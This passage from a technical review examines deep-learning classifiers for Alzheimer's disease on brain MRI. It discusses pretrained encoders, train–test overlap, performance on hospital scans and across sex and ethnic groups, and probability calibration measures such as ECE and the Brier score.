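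Contrastive pretraining raised the CNN's AUC by six points. The frozen encoder also beat the CNN trained from scratch, so its features retained signs of AD despite the cropping and enlarging. The transformer performed worse after pretraining with masked autoencoding than when trained from scratch. Kaczmarek and colleagues attribute its poor performance to transformers' need for more data.

The standard deviations reflect only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty that comes from having 15 patients. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the 95% interval in this test set is about 0.84 to 1 for an AUC of 0.929 and about 0.75 to 0.99 for an AUC of 0.869. Both networks classified the same people, so the difference between them is more certain than the two separate intervals suggest. Still, each patient accounts for a fifteenth of the AUC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top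 would raise it by 6.7 points, more than the gain from pretraining.

The experiment shows that the network can adapt to a new cohort, because it trained on diagnosed AIBL participants before classifying other AIBL participants. It does not show how well a finished classifier would perform on AIBL without retraining. A hospital copying the procedure would need its own diagnosed patients. AIBL was also easy to adapt to because it resembles ADNI, which supplied almost half of the pretraining scans.

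The supervised CNN was trained only on the 106 AIBL participants, although it could also have used ADNI's diagnoses. Wen and colleagues' whole-brain network, trained on ADNI's labels, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on AIBL without training on any AIBL diagnoses. Its AUC was probably at least that high. A stronger baseline would therefore be a CNN trained on ADNI's diagnoses and then fine-tuned on the same 106 people. Without this baseline, the study cannot show that contrastive pretraining helps a developer who already has ADNI's labels.

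Kaczmarek and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder with 20% of the training labels, about ten people per class. The AUC fell by about four points but was still higher than that of the supervised CNN trained on all 106 people. They ran this test with only one random seed, although the full-data results had varied by about three points between runs, and a different 20 people could have given a different result. The validation set also included 230 diagnosed people, so if it guided any choices, the study used far more than 20 diagnoses.

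### Frozen encoders with few labels

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, tested training with fewer labels more systematically. They trained their encoder, BrainDINO, on about 6.6 million two-dimensional slices from 20 datasets, none of which was ADNI. They used self-distillation, a mean-teacher method in which the student and the teacher receive different crops of the same slice. They then froze the encoder and trained small classifiers on ADNI scans, with nobody in both the training and test sets, and repeated this for five splits of 382 people.

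| Frozen encoder | Pretraining images | AD against CN, 10% of labels | AD against CN, all labels | MCI against CN, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | Brain MRI slices | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.701 |
| DINOv3 | Everyday photographs | not given here | 0.788 | 0.628 |
| BrainMVP | Brain MRI | 0.699 | 0.712 | 0.646 |
| BM-MAE | Brain MRI | 0.657 | 0.707 | 0.633 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.670 | 0.725 | 0.588 |

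With a tenth of the labels, BrainDINO separated AD from CN better than the other brain encoders did with all of them. But all the encoders were frozen, which favours BrainDINO because it was designed to be used that way, while Wu and colleagues note that the others typically need fine-tuning to perform well. DINOv3, which was trained on photographs, also beat the three other brain encoders at this task, and the difference between it and BrainDINO was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Pretraining on brain scans therefore does not guarantee a better representation for AD.

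All the models compared with BrainDINO had some pretraining, so the comparison does not show how much BrainDINO improves on a purely supervised network. The CNN that Bron and colleagues trained on ADNI's labels had an AUC of 0.933 for AD against controls, but they used data from more than twice as many people. BrainDINO's 95% interval for this task runs from 0.754 to 0.947. According to *BrainG3N* (2026), a study of a competing encoder, BrainDINO's developers had not released its weights, which prevents other teams from testing it on their own data.

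Wu and colleagues also used an OASIS sample with 195 people for training and 40 for testing. BrainDINO's AUC was 0.837 with 10% of the labels and stayed between 0.815 and 0.837 as the share rose to 100%. DINOv3's AUC with 10% of the labels was 0.329, much worse than guessing. The test set of 40 people is too small for either the flat curve or the very low score to show much about how many labels an encoder needs.

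Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, used as few as one labelled person per class. They pretrained 3D transformers on 20,000 scans, using masked autoencoding or JEPA and six levels of image preparation. The lightest level standardised orientation, voxel size and brightness. A much heavier one also corrected uneven brightness, removed the skull and aligned each brain with a template, and took 18 times as much computing time.

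The encoders were tested on distinguishing mild cognitive impairment from healthy cognition in 235 people from OASIS-1. A frozen encoder, pretrained with masked autoencoding and used with heavily preprocessed scans, had AUCs of 0.522, 0.650, 0.703 and 0.721 with 1, 4, 16 and 32 labelled people per class. The best of five published encoders reached 0.672 with 32 per class. A transformer trained from scratch on the full training set of about 170 people reached 0.666, which is lower than the 0.721 that the masked-autoencoding encoder reached with 64 labelled people in total.

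Several choices favoured the pretrained encoders. Pang and colleagues report the best of their twelve encoders in each condition, selected by the same AUC they report. They also chose one training setting using the full training set before reducing the number of labels, so the few-label results relied on more diagnoses than stated. Pretraining gave a clear advantage only with heavier preparation of the scans. With light preparation and all the labels, the pretrained encoders scored 0.676 and 0.679, hardly better than the 0.666 from training from scratch.

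The transformer trained from scratch was also a weak baseline. Sifat and colleagues appear to have used the same 235 people, and their supervised 3D CNN had an AUC of 0.778, while the best pretrained encoder had 0.753 with all the labels. The two studies used different folds, and Sifat and colleagues also gave their network tissue maps. Even so, these results give a developer no reason to choose the pretrained encoder over the CNN. If the groups are the same, 30 of the 100 impaired people had a Clinical Dementia Rating of 1 or more, so the task included people with dementia as well as people with MCI.

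### Hospitals that supplied no training labels

FOMO25, a 2025 competition for brain MRI foundation models, offers the best evidence that pretraining can help across hospitals. In *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026) evaluated 19 models from 16 teams on three tasks: detecting an infarct (tissue that has died for lack of blood), outlining a meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain), and estimating a person's age. None of the tasks involved diagnosing AD. For fine-tuning, the teams had 21 infarct cases and 23 meningioma cases from Indian hospitals, and 200 brain-age cases from Boston. The test scans came from Danish hospitals.

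Sixteen of the 19 models ranked above supervised networks trained on the same labels. For infarcts, the best pretrained model had an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.579 for the supervised network. The best pretrained model had no Danish training scans, but it also outperformed a supervised network trained on 80 Danish scans, which had an AUC of 0.684.

The 21-point gain was the best of 19 entries and overstates what a typical team achieved. The median infarct AUC was 0.639, six points above the supervised network's, and six models scored below that network. The teams could also submit to a Danish validation set as often as they liked, which let them choose designs that suited the hospitals it came from. Each team fine-tuned in its own way, so Munk and colleagues could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of engineering.

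Scale made little difference. Larger encoders ranked at most slightly better, and longer pretraining brought no meaningful gain. Teams in one track had to pretrain on the same collection of 60,529 scans, while teams in the other could use any data, and one used more than a million scans. The best AUC for infarcts was 0.789 in the restricted track and 0.671 in the open track, although the teams in the two tracks were mostly different. *From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges* (2026), by a winning team, reports that no transformer matched the best CNNs in FOMO25 or in a parallel competition.

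These results may not carry over to AD. An infarct or a meningioma is a local abnormality, while AD causes a gradual loss of tissue that overlaps with normal ageing. The infarct and meningioma tasks also used other types of MRI than the T1-weighted scans that most AD classifiers read. Predicting brain age is the closest of the three tasks to classifying AD. The best pretrained model in the restricted track was off by 11.0 years on average, compared with 16.8 for supervised training on the same labels. A team in the open track cut the error to 6.8 years by using a large set of scans with known ages. When many labelled scans are available, training on the labels may improve accuracy more than self-supervised pretraining does.

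Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this pretraining on AD. They pretrained transformers on 69,878 scans, mostly from UK Biobank, then trained them on 1,453 people from ADNI to distinguish CN, MCI and AD. They compared these transformers with a CNN trained from scratch and a linear model that used 178 measurements of the volume, area and thickness of brain regions. They tested all the models on people from seven other cohorts: NACC, AIBL, four releases of OASIS and a British cohort called MIRIAD.

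A transformer that had also learned to outline brain regions during pretraining had the highest AUC on ADNI and on six of the seven other cohorts. Its lead over the CNN and the linear model was statistically significant only on OASIS-2, which has 150 people. The seven cohorts are also not fully independent, because ADNI overlaps with NACC and the OASIS releases overlap with each other. With more than a thousand diagnoses available, pretraining on 69,878 extra scans therefore made no clear difference in telling the three groups apart, on familiar or unfamiliar cohorts. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the AD test with fewer labels, so pretraining could still help when diagnoses are scarce.

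Pretraining did help the models estimate age, even when they had 62,890 labelled scans to train on. The transformer that had learned brain regions was off by 4.2 years on healthy people from ADNI and NACC. A transformer pretrained with ordinary masked autoencoding was off by over a year more, and the CNN did worst. The differences came mainly from people over 80, who were rare in the training data. Pretraining may therefore help with types of patients that are rare in a training set, but age is a much stronger signal in a scan than early AD.

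An encoder's performance can also depend on how a hospital prepares its scans. Pang and colleagues pretrained a JEPA encoder on heavily prepared scans. Its AUC was 0.753 on OASIS-1 scans prepared the same way but 0.638 on lightly prepared ones, even with a new classifier trained for those scans. An encoder pretrained on lightly prepared scans also did better on heavily prepared OASIS-1 scans (0.729) than on lightly prepared ones (0.676). These differences are uncertain because they come from only 235 people.

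### Test scans inside the pretraining collection

Pretraining collections draw on so many public datasets that they often include the cohorts developers later test on. Yu and colleagues left BrainIAC out of their AD comparison because its pretraining data contained several of their test cohorts. Developers can defend this overlap by pointing out that pretraining uses no diagnostic labels, so the encoder may have memorised a test participant's scan but not the diagnosis. On similar grounds, Wen and colleagues expected pretraining an autoencoder on the whole dataset to be less harmful than a wrong data split.

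The random-label test can't detect this kind of overlap. If an encoder is pretrained on every scan without labels, and a classifier is then trained on random diagnoses for some of the people, the classifier will still be right about half the time on everyone else. Any harm from the overlap is more subtle. The encoder may represent the scans it was trained on more accurately than new ones, and it has already adjusted to the test cohort's scanners.

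Pang and colleagues found that 37 of their 235 OASIS-1 test scans were also in the pretraining collection. To test the effect of this overlap, they removed those scans from the collection and repeated the analysis. The table shows the AUC before and after the removal, with the encoder frozen.

| Method | Preparation in pretraining | Preparation of OASIS-1 scans | With the 37 scans | Without them |
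|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Light | Light | 0.676 | 0.664 |
| JEPA | Light | Heavy | 0.729 | 0.721 |
| JEPA | Heavy | Light | 0.638 | 0.605 |
| JEPA | Heavy | Heavy | 0.753 | 0.697 |
| Masked autoencoding | Light | Light | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Masked autoencoding | Light | Heavy | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Masked autoencoding | Heavy | Light | 0.657 | 0.659 |
| Masked autoencoding | Heavy | Heavy | 0.746 | 0.753 |

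Five of the eight scores fell and three rose, and the average drop was 1.6 points. Wen, Yagis and their colleagues found that splitting labelled data by slice inflated accuracy by 20 points or more, so the smaller drop here supports the view that unlabelled overlap does less harm. A drop of 1.6 points is still too large to ignore in a field where new methods often claim gains of a few points. The highest score in the first column, which Pang and colleagues used to show that their encoders were competitive, fell by almost six points.

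The experiment may also underestimate the effect of overlap. Only 16% of the test scans were in the pretraining data, whereas all of them would be if the collection included the whole test cohort. Pang and colleagues also searched for identical files, which misses other scans of the same people. Their collection included 341 scans from OASIS-2, which shares participants with OASIS-1, so some test participants probably remained in the pretraining data after the 37 scans were removed.

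Keeping test participants out of pretraining removes the first problem, but the encoder can still learn from other people's scans made on the same scanners. Ergün and colleagues reserved 496 ADNI participants for training and testing classifiers but pretrained on the rest of ADNI, so their scores measure performance on new people from a cohort used in pretraining. Kaczmarek and colleagues held out all of AIBL, and Wu and colleagues held out all of ADNI, which is closer to testing at a hospital that contributed no scans to pretraining. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes an encoder pretrained on about 425,717 scans. Its AD test uses participants from BrainLat, a Latin American dataset, who were not in the pretraining data. One version of the test adds frontotemporal dementia as a third class.

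Other teams can check for overlap only if they know whose scans an encoder was trained on. Ergün and colleagues published the identifiers of everyone in their pretraining, training and test sets. A team can use these identifiers to exclude those people from its own test set, although matching by identifier alone can miss some overlaps.

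## Hospital scans and under-represented populations

Testing on a held-out cohort shows how a classifier performs on new research volunteers. Volunteers in the main cohorts are mostly White, well educated and North American. Classifiers have been much less accurate on routine hospital scans, and audits have found that some miss more patients in certain groups than in others.

### How routine care differs from a research cohort

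Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) point out in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* that research cohorts standardise the images and select the people. ADNI, for example, calibrates its scanners with a reference object and excludes people with a history of head trauma or of other neurological or psychiatric disorders. Many AD patients in ordinary clinics have a second condition, such as damaged blood vessels in the brain.

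Hospital archives also contain images that a research study would reject or repeat. *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* uses brain scans from 39 hospitals in the Greater Paris area. Its researchers grade each scan from 0 to 2 for poor contrast, movement and noise, and count it as low quality if any grade is 2. Some patients had been injected with gadolinium, which changes the brightness of blood vessels and some lesions.

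Hospital controls also differ from the healthy volunteers used as controls in research datasets. They are patients whom a doctor sent for a scan, perhaps because of headaches, seizures or a fall, so their brains may be abnormal in some other way. Researchers usually have to infer diagnoses from the codes and prescriptions in patients' medical records, because nobody examined these patients for a study.

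*Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) tested how well classifiers could distinguish people with dementia from people with neither a dementia diagnosis nor brain lesions, using scans from the Paris archive. This task is considered easy in research cohorts, but balanced accuracy was only 64.1%, according to *Real‐world brain imaging in a population‐based cohort enables accurate markers for dementia*. The task would be even harder in ordinary practice, because the comparison group would include patients with lesions.

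### The Mass General Brigham study

In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) trained 3D networks on 17,076 scans made in routine care at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1995 and 2018. The 18,914 test scans were made at the same hospital after 2018, at Brigham and Women's Hospital, or at other hospitals and brought in by patients. The images varied too much for the usual alignment software, so the team only reoriented them and resized them to 96 × 96 × 96 voxels.

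A patient counted as having AD if the records showed a prescription for one of four dementia drugs or a diagnostic code for the disease. Doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for other dementias, so the label is closer to "treated for dementia" than to AD. (The paper gives the code as G35, which is multiple sclerosis, probably a misprint for G30, Alzheimer's disease.) The team excluded patients with a recorded stroke, brain tumour or head injury, which made the test easier than real hospital use.

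People with AD are older than other patients, so a network can use signs of age to predict the diagnosis. Leming and colleagues tried to remove the influence of age and ten other confounders. Six of the ten described the patient (sex, ethnic group, religion, marital status, employment, and whether the person was an inpatient or an outpatient), and four were technical settings of the scan. They used adversarial training, with these confounders in place of the site. One network, the encoder, reduces each scan to 1,024 features. A second network, the regressor, tries to predict the diagnosis and all 11 confounders from those features. The encoder learns to produce features from which the regressor predicts the correct diagnosis but, for each confounder, the same fixed value for every patient.

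After training, the regressor predicted every confounder at close to chance level, whereas a network without adversarial training predicted age and sex very well. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the encoder was trained against that particular regressor. A new regressor trained on the encoder's final features might still recover a patient's age.

The team trained ten such networks and averaged their outputs. The system classified a scan only if the average probability of one class was above 0.9. The table compares this system with ten plain networks that used the same rule. The age-matched sample has roughly equal numbers of people with and without AD, all over 55. The last column is calculated from the others.

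| Test scans | Networks | Accuracy on all scans | Scans classified | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-matched, 3,948 | Adversarial | 57.9% | 706 (17.9%) | 79.2% | 53% |
| | Plain | 57.9% | 1,238 (31.4%) | 68.4% | 53% |
| Whole test set, 18,914 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 5,564 (29.4%) | 90.2% | 67% |
| | Plain | 74.0% | 8,979 (47.5%) | 85.8% | 63% |

Leming and colleagues emphasise the rise from 68.4% to 79.2% on age-matched scans, but the adversarial networks classified far fewer scans than the plain networks. When both systems had to classify every scan, their accuracy was identical. The plain networks might also have done better than 68.4% if they had classified only their 706 most confident cases. A fair comparison would have both systems classify the same number of scans.

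The 90.2% figure also depends on age differences between the groups. On age-matched scans, the same system was 79.2% accurate and classified a smaller share of them. The mix of patients and controls may also have changed, and that mix affects plain accuracy.

Some of the highest accuracies come from very few scans. The abstract reports 90.3% for Brigham and Women's Hospital, where 28 of 31 scans were classified correctly, and 81.0% for other hospitals, where 17 of 21 were. The 95% confidence intervals are 75% to 97% and 60% to 92%, respectively. On 471 classified scans from before 2019, accuracy at Brigham and Women's was 75.4%.

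The system did not classify 13,350 scans, or 70.6% of the test set. In the age-matched sample it did not classify 82%, and its most likely label for those scans was barely more accurate than chance. A radiologist would have to read all the unclassified scans without the system's help. These scans are unlikely to be a random selection, because Leming and colleagues describe them as a mixture of unfamiliar images and intermediate cases. Patients with mild atrophy, a second disease or a scan from an old machine may therefore be the least likely to get an answer, although doctors often most need help with these patients. A hospital would also have to check whether the system declines to classify scans more often for some groups of patients than others.

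The hospital images did contain usable information, since similar networks identified a patient's sex correctly in 85.7% of all scans and in 96.7% of the half with confident predictions. Leming and colleagues attribute part of the difference in performance between the tasks to labels, because records of AD are often wrong and records of sex rarely are. Sex is also easier to see in a scan than AD, so the comparison cannot show how much of the error comes from wrong diagnoses.

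### A network that rates atrophy

Mårtensson and colleagues avoided the problem of unreliable diagnoses by studying AVRA, a network that rates shrinkage in and around the hippocampus instead of diagnosing AD. It predicts the score a radiologist would give on a standard scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). One neuroradiologist rated all 3,117 scans without knowing the patients' age or sex. Different diagnostic rules therefore cannot explain a drop in AVRA's agreement with the neuroradiologist from one cohort to another.

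The clinical scans included patients with AD, dementia with Lewy bodies and Parkinson's disease from 12 European sites. The team set aside two of these sites, each with a single scanner, as examples of clinics that might adopt the network. They varied the training data but always used 1,568 people. For every person they added from another source, they removed someone from ADNI with the same rating, so any improvement came from variety, not a larger sample.

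The table shows weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two radiologists typically reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

| Training data | ADNI | Clinic 1 (101 people) | Clinic 2 (165 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI only | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| ADNI and AddNeuroMed, a similar research cohort | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ADNI and a Swedish memory clinic | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
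| ADNI and the ten other European sites | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| All of these | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

When trained only on ADNI, the network worked about as well at Clinic 2 as on ADNI. At Clinic 1, where the scans had visibly different contrast, it failed and consistently rated atrophy lower than the radiologist did. Testing only at Clinic 2 would not have revealed this problem.

Adding a second research cohort did not help, because its protocol was designed to match ADNI's. Adding 318 people from one Swedish clinic raised agreement (kappa) at Clinic 1 from 0.34 to 0.51, although the training data included no scans from Clinic 1. Adding the ten European sites seems to have helped less, but kappa depends on rounding to whole scores. Squared error, which needs no rounding, fell almost as much with the European sites (from 0.75 to 0.44) as with the Swedish clinic (to 0.40). Wider training did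 not reduce agreement on ADNI. It brought agreement at Clinic 1 close to the range for two radiologists but did not improve it at Clinic 2.

The network's atrophy ratings agreed with the radiologist's at least as well for patients with Lewy body dementia (0.63) or Parkinson's dementia (0.69) as for patients with AD (0.51). A rating of atrophy means the same thing in each disease. But Mårtensson and colleagues expect that a classifier trained only on AD and healthy brains would usually mistake Lewy body dementia for AD. Good agreement on atrophy is therefore not evidence that a network could diagnose these patients.

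### Who is in the research cohorts

The people in the training data also come from a narrow part of the population. Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, give counts for 9,007 people who were cognitively normal or had dementia of the Alzheimer's type. They pool NACC with SCAN, a related imaging collection, and ADNI with a cohort from South Texas. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, give counts for OASIS-3. The table also includes SILCODE, a Beijing cohort that Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*, used to test a North American classifier.

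| Data | People | Location | Ethnic make-up | Years of education: healthy, dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACC and SCAN | 6,676 | United States | 75% non-Hispanic White, 15% African American, 7% Hispanic, 4% other | 16.2, 15.3 |
| ADNI and South Texas | 2,331 | United States and Canada | 69% non-Hispanic White, 12% African American, 11% Hispanic, 8% other | 16.4, 15.4 |
| OASIS-3 | 1,299 | United States | 85% White, 15% Black (other groups left out) | not given |
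| SILCODE | 722 | Beijing | Han Chinese | 11.9, 9.6 (averaged over scans) |

ADNI alone is probably less diverse than the second row suggests, because many of the Hispanic participants likely came from a South Texas cohort. Achara and colleagues used scans of 1,645 people from ADNI's early phases to study sex, but had only 85 Black participants for their study of race. AIBL, the other common test cohort, recruits in Australia, so a classifier can pass tests on all the usual cohorts without ever classifying a patient from Asia, Africa or Latin America.

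In NACC and SCAN, Hispanic people with dementia averaged 11.8 years of education and White people with dementia averaged 15.7. Sixteen years corresponds to a US university degree.

The imbalance is larger among patients than among healthy volunteers. In the pooled ADNI and South Texas data, 231 African American participants were healthy and only 46 had dementia. If a network detected 37 of those 46, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 67% to 89%. A test set with a fifth of the data would include about nine of these patients, too few to reveal even a large disadvantage.

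### Why a classifier can miss more patients in one group

A higher rate of missed patients in a group can have several causes:

- *Lower accuracy.* The network separates patients from healthy people less well in that group. The AUC within the group is lower, and changing the cut-off cannot fully make up for it.
- *A shifted threshold.* Everyone in the group, ill or healthy, gets lower scores. The AUC is unchanged, but at the usual cut-off sensitivity falls and specificity rises. A new cut-off corrects this.
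- *Less accurate labels.* More people in the group have a wrong diagnosis. If a person labelled AD does not have the disease and the network finds no atrophy, the test counts a correct reading as an error. The AUC falls here too, so only biomarkers, autopsies or a careful second diagnosis can distinguish this from a failing network.

### Audits by sex and age

Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, tested a 3D CNN on ADNI scans. They selected women and men of similar age, with 153 healthy people and 63 people with AD of each sex. Balanced accuracy was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. The network detected 84% of the AD cases in women and 71% of those in men.

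A shifted threshold cannot explain this gap, because specificity was also higher for women, as was the AUC (0.950, against 0.862 for men). Patients of both sexes had similar scores on two of three clinical scales. On the third, the men seemed slightly more ill in some of the samples, which should have made them easier to detect. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest that AD varies more among men, that more of the men may have vascular disease, or that healthy men may tolerate more brain damage before symptoms appear. In the last two cases, the diagnoses would match the scans less closely.

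The size of the gap is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.0000024 implies. Each test set had only 18 people with AD. The team treated 50 training runs as independent, though the runs drew repeatedly on the same people. Even if every selected participant had been in a test set, the Hanley–McNeil formula would put the difference in AUC between about 0.02 and 0.16.

A second audit, *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, had similar results. A deep network using imaging features had an AUC of 0.924 for AD overall, but it did better on women than on men and worse on people over 80. The difference by race was not significant, which may be because the difference was small or because the groups were too small to show it.

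Two experiments tested different kinds of sex imbalance in training data and got different results. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, varied the share of women in the training set of a 3D CNN and found no clear advantage for whichever sex was in the majority. Achara and colleagues used training sets in which most patients were of one sex and most healthy people of the other, and a test set with the reverse pattern. They found that the skewed training data lowered accuracy, especially in recognising AD.

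In that design, networks can use sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, just as they can use the scanner. They identify sex easily, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.93 on ADNI. They also identified Black participants in OASIS-3 with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.91, although the test set included only 39. Accuracy dropped less when Achara and colleagues skewed the data by race, but they had too few Black participants to create a strong imbalance. Together, the two studies suggest that a link between sex and diagnosis in the training data does more harm than unequal numbers of women and men.

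### Audits by race and ethnicity

Ho and colleagues made the largest controlled comparison of ethnic groups. From NACC and SCAN, they selected 142 people with dementia and 142 healthy people from each of three groups, matched for age and sex. They used XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, and trained it on all three groups together, 100 times with different splits. Its inputs were the volumes of 144 brain regions, so the results may not apply fully to 3D networks. Some figures below are calculated from the averages and gaps they report.

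| Group | Patients missed | Healthy people flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 12% | 19% | 85% |
| African American | 30% | 14% | 78% |
| Hispanic | 26% | 19% | 78% |

With 142 patients per group, the 95% interval for the gap in missed cases is roughly 9 to 28 percentage points between White and African American patients and 5 to 23 points between White and Hispanic patients. Ho and colleagues report much smaller p-values than these intervals imply, but they reused the same people across their 100 runs.

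The gaps for the two groups seem to have different causes. Healthy Hispanic and White people were flagged equally often, so moving the cut-off for Hispanic participants to miss fewer patients would produce more false alarms. African American participants had more missed patients and fewer false alarms than White participants, as would happen if the cut-off were shifted. But the shift seems to explain only part of the gap. If the scores of healthy people and patients followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flagged 19% of healthy African American participants would still miss about 24% of African American patients.

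Diagnostic labels may also be less accurate for African American and Hispanic participants, because clinical diagnosis relies on cognitive tests, and education and language affect test scores. In the full NACC sample, healthy African American and Hispanic participants averaged 27.9 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, compared with 29.0 for healthy White participants. If 21% of the Hispanic patients had healthy-looking brains and were misdiagnosed, and no White patients were, misdiagnosis would explain the whole gap in missed cases between the two groups.

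Other results from the study make that explanation less likely. A model trained only on Hispanic participants had a balanced accuracy of about 84% for that group, despite training on far fewer people. RegAlign, a training method the team designed, uses a few labelled scans from the under-represented group and gives more weight to the rarer class. It reduced missed cases to 15% for African American patients and 11% for Hispanic patients. A classifier could hardly have achieved these results on held-out people if a fifth of the Hispanic patients had been wrongly labelled and had healthy-looking brains. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what the original model had learned.

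An earlier analysis of NACC data, *Addressing AI Bias in MRI‐Based Dementia Classification Among Hispanic Individuals*, compared 2,541 White participants with 249 Hispanic participants, about 114 of whom had dementia. After the training data were reweighted to resemble the other group, the remaining gap in balanced accuracy was 6 points for the model trained on White participants and 1.5 points for the model trained on Hispanic participants.

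An audit of hospital scans found smaller differences. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) tested a pretrained encoder on several conditions, including dementia, at the New York hospital system NYU Langone. The AUC was broadly similar across age, sex and race. The main differences were between scanner manufacturers, on two types of scan other than T1. Most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines. Because the audit compares AUCs, it would not show whether a decision threshold was wrong for one group.

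### A North American classifier in Beijing

Lu and colleagues tested whether a classifier can transfer to a different population without retraining. They pretrained a 3D network on brain scans from more than 200 sites and scanners, then trained it to recognise AD with 6,856 scans from about 1,078 ADNI participants. Its AUC was above 0.96 on ADNI and three other cohorts from North America and Australia. On SILCODE, the AUC was 0.913, with a 95% interval of 0.883 to 0.940. Using one scan per person gave almost the same result.

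The network passed the test of distinguishing AD dementia from normal cognition, which used 125 scans from patients and 348 from healthy people. This was an easy version of the test. SILCODE counts people as having AD only if their Clinical Dementia Rating is at least 1, and its patients averaged 17.0 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, compared with 23.2 for the ADNI patients in Wen and colleagues' study. Less education may account for some of the difference, but many of the SILCODE patients were clearly at a later stage. They were also nearly six years older than the healthy group, so classifying people by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.68.

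SILCODE is also a research cohort, and all its scans came from one machine at one Beijing hospital. The result is good evidence that a network trained mostly on White North Americans can recognise established AD in Chinese patients, but not that it would work on routine scans from Chinese hospitals.

Lu and colleagues found that the best cut-off shifted to 0.38 on SILCODE, where it gave a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 85.6%. Both figures are probably a little too high because they chose the cut-off on the same scans. They warn that the score should not be read as a probability of AD without recalibration.

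Predicting who would develop AD was much harder. Of 124 people who had MCI at the start, the network put 82 in the high-risk group and 42 in the low-risk group. During follow-up, 49 people in the high-risk group and 8 in the low-risk group developed AD. The network flagged 86% of those who progressed but also 49% of those who did not, for a balanced accuracy of 0.68. These figures ignore differences in length of follow-up, and some people in the high-risk group may progress later.

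According to the abstract, the model identified 90.5% of high-risk individuals two to three years before diagnosis. That figure is the share of scans, probably 19 of 21, taken in that interval from people who went on to develop AD, so it does not account for false alarms. Of the 474 people without dementia whom Lu and colleagues followed, 177 were in the high-risk group, and 125 of those had not developed AD by their last visit.

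Transfer to Argentina was less successful, though the study used a different kind of scan. Massaroli, Chaves and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations*, trained networks on ADNI's PET scans of sugar use in the brain. The AUC of one network fell from 0.96 on ADNI to 0.73 and 0.82 on two sets of patients from a Buenos Aires clinic. The Argentine labels came from biomarkers and PET images, while ADNI's came from clinical diagnoses, and people with MCI could be in either class. The scanner also differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to the population alone.

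## Calibration, uncertainty and abstention

A calibrated network's probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80 of every 100 people given an 80% probability of AD have the disease. Doctors need this agreement to weigh a result against other evidence. A network may rank the people at a new hospital correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. The classifier that Lu and colleagues tested in Beijing, for example, ranked people well but needed recalibration. A system that abstains on doubtful scans also needs a measure of uncertainty that still works on new patients.

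### Why good ranking does not guarantee good probabilities

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a network gives two patients AD probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and two healthy people 0.4 and 0.2, its AUC is 1. If it instead gave the patients 0.99 and 0.97 and the healthy people 0.94 and 0.92, the AUC would still be 1, but both healthy people would appear almost certain to have AD.

Training tends to make probabilities too extreme. Once a large network classifies every training scan correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by moving its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. It then gives equally extreme probabilities for new people's scans, which it often misclassifies. Some developers counter this with label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct diagnosis. Too much smoothing makes the network underconfident, meaning that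 it is right more often than its probabilities imply.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups test participants into bins by predicted probability. For each bin, it plots the share of people who have AD against the average prediction. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the network overestimates the risk.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

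ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of people in bin b, N is the total number of people, o_b is the observed share of people in the bin with AD, and p_b is their average predicted probability of AD. Many papers use a version that groups people by the probability of the predicted diagnosis and compares that probability with accuracy.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each prediction p and the outcome y, which is 1 for AD and 0 otherwise:

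Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In a hypothetical test of 100 people, the network gives 40 of them a 0.9 probability of AD, and 28 (70%) have it. It gives the other 60 a probability of 0.2, and 12 (20%) have AD. Only the first group is miscalibrated, by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The Brier score is 0.196. Changing 0.9 to 0.7 would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.180, while the AUC would stay at 0.75.

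A low ECE alone does not make a network useful. Giving all 100 people a probability of 0.4, the share who have AD, also produces an ECE of zero, but it does not distinguish people with AD from those without it. The Brier score rises to 0.240 because of this failure.

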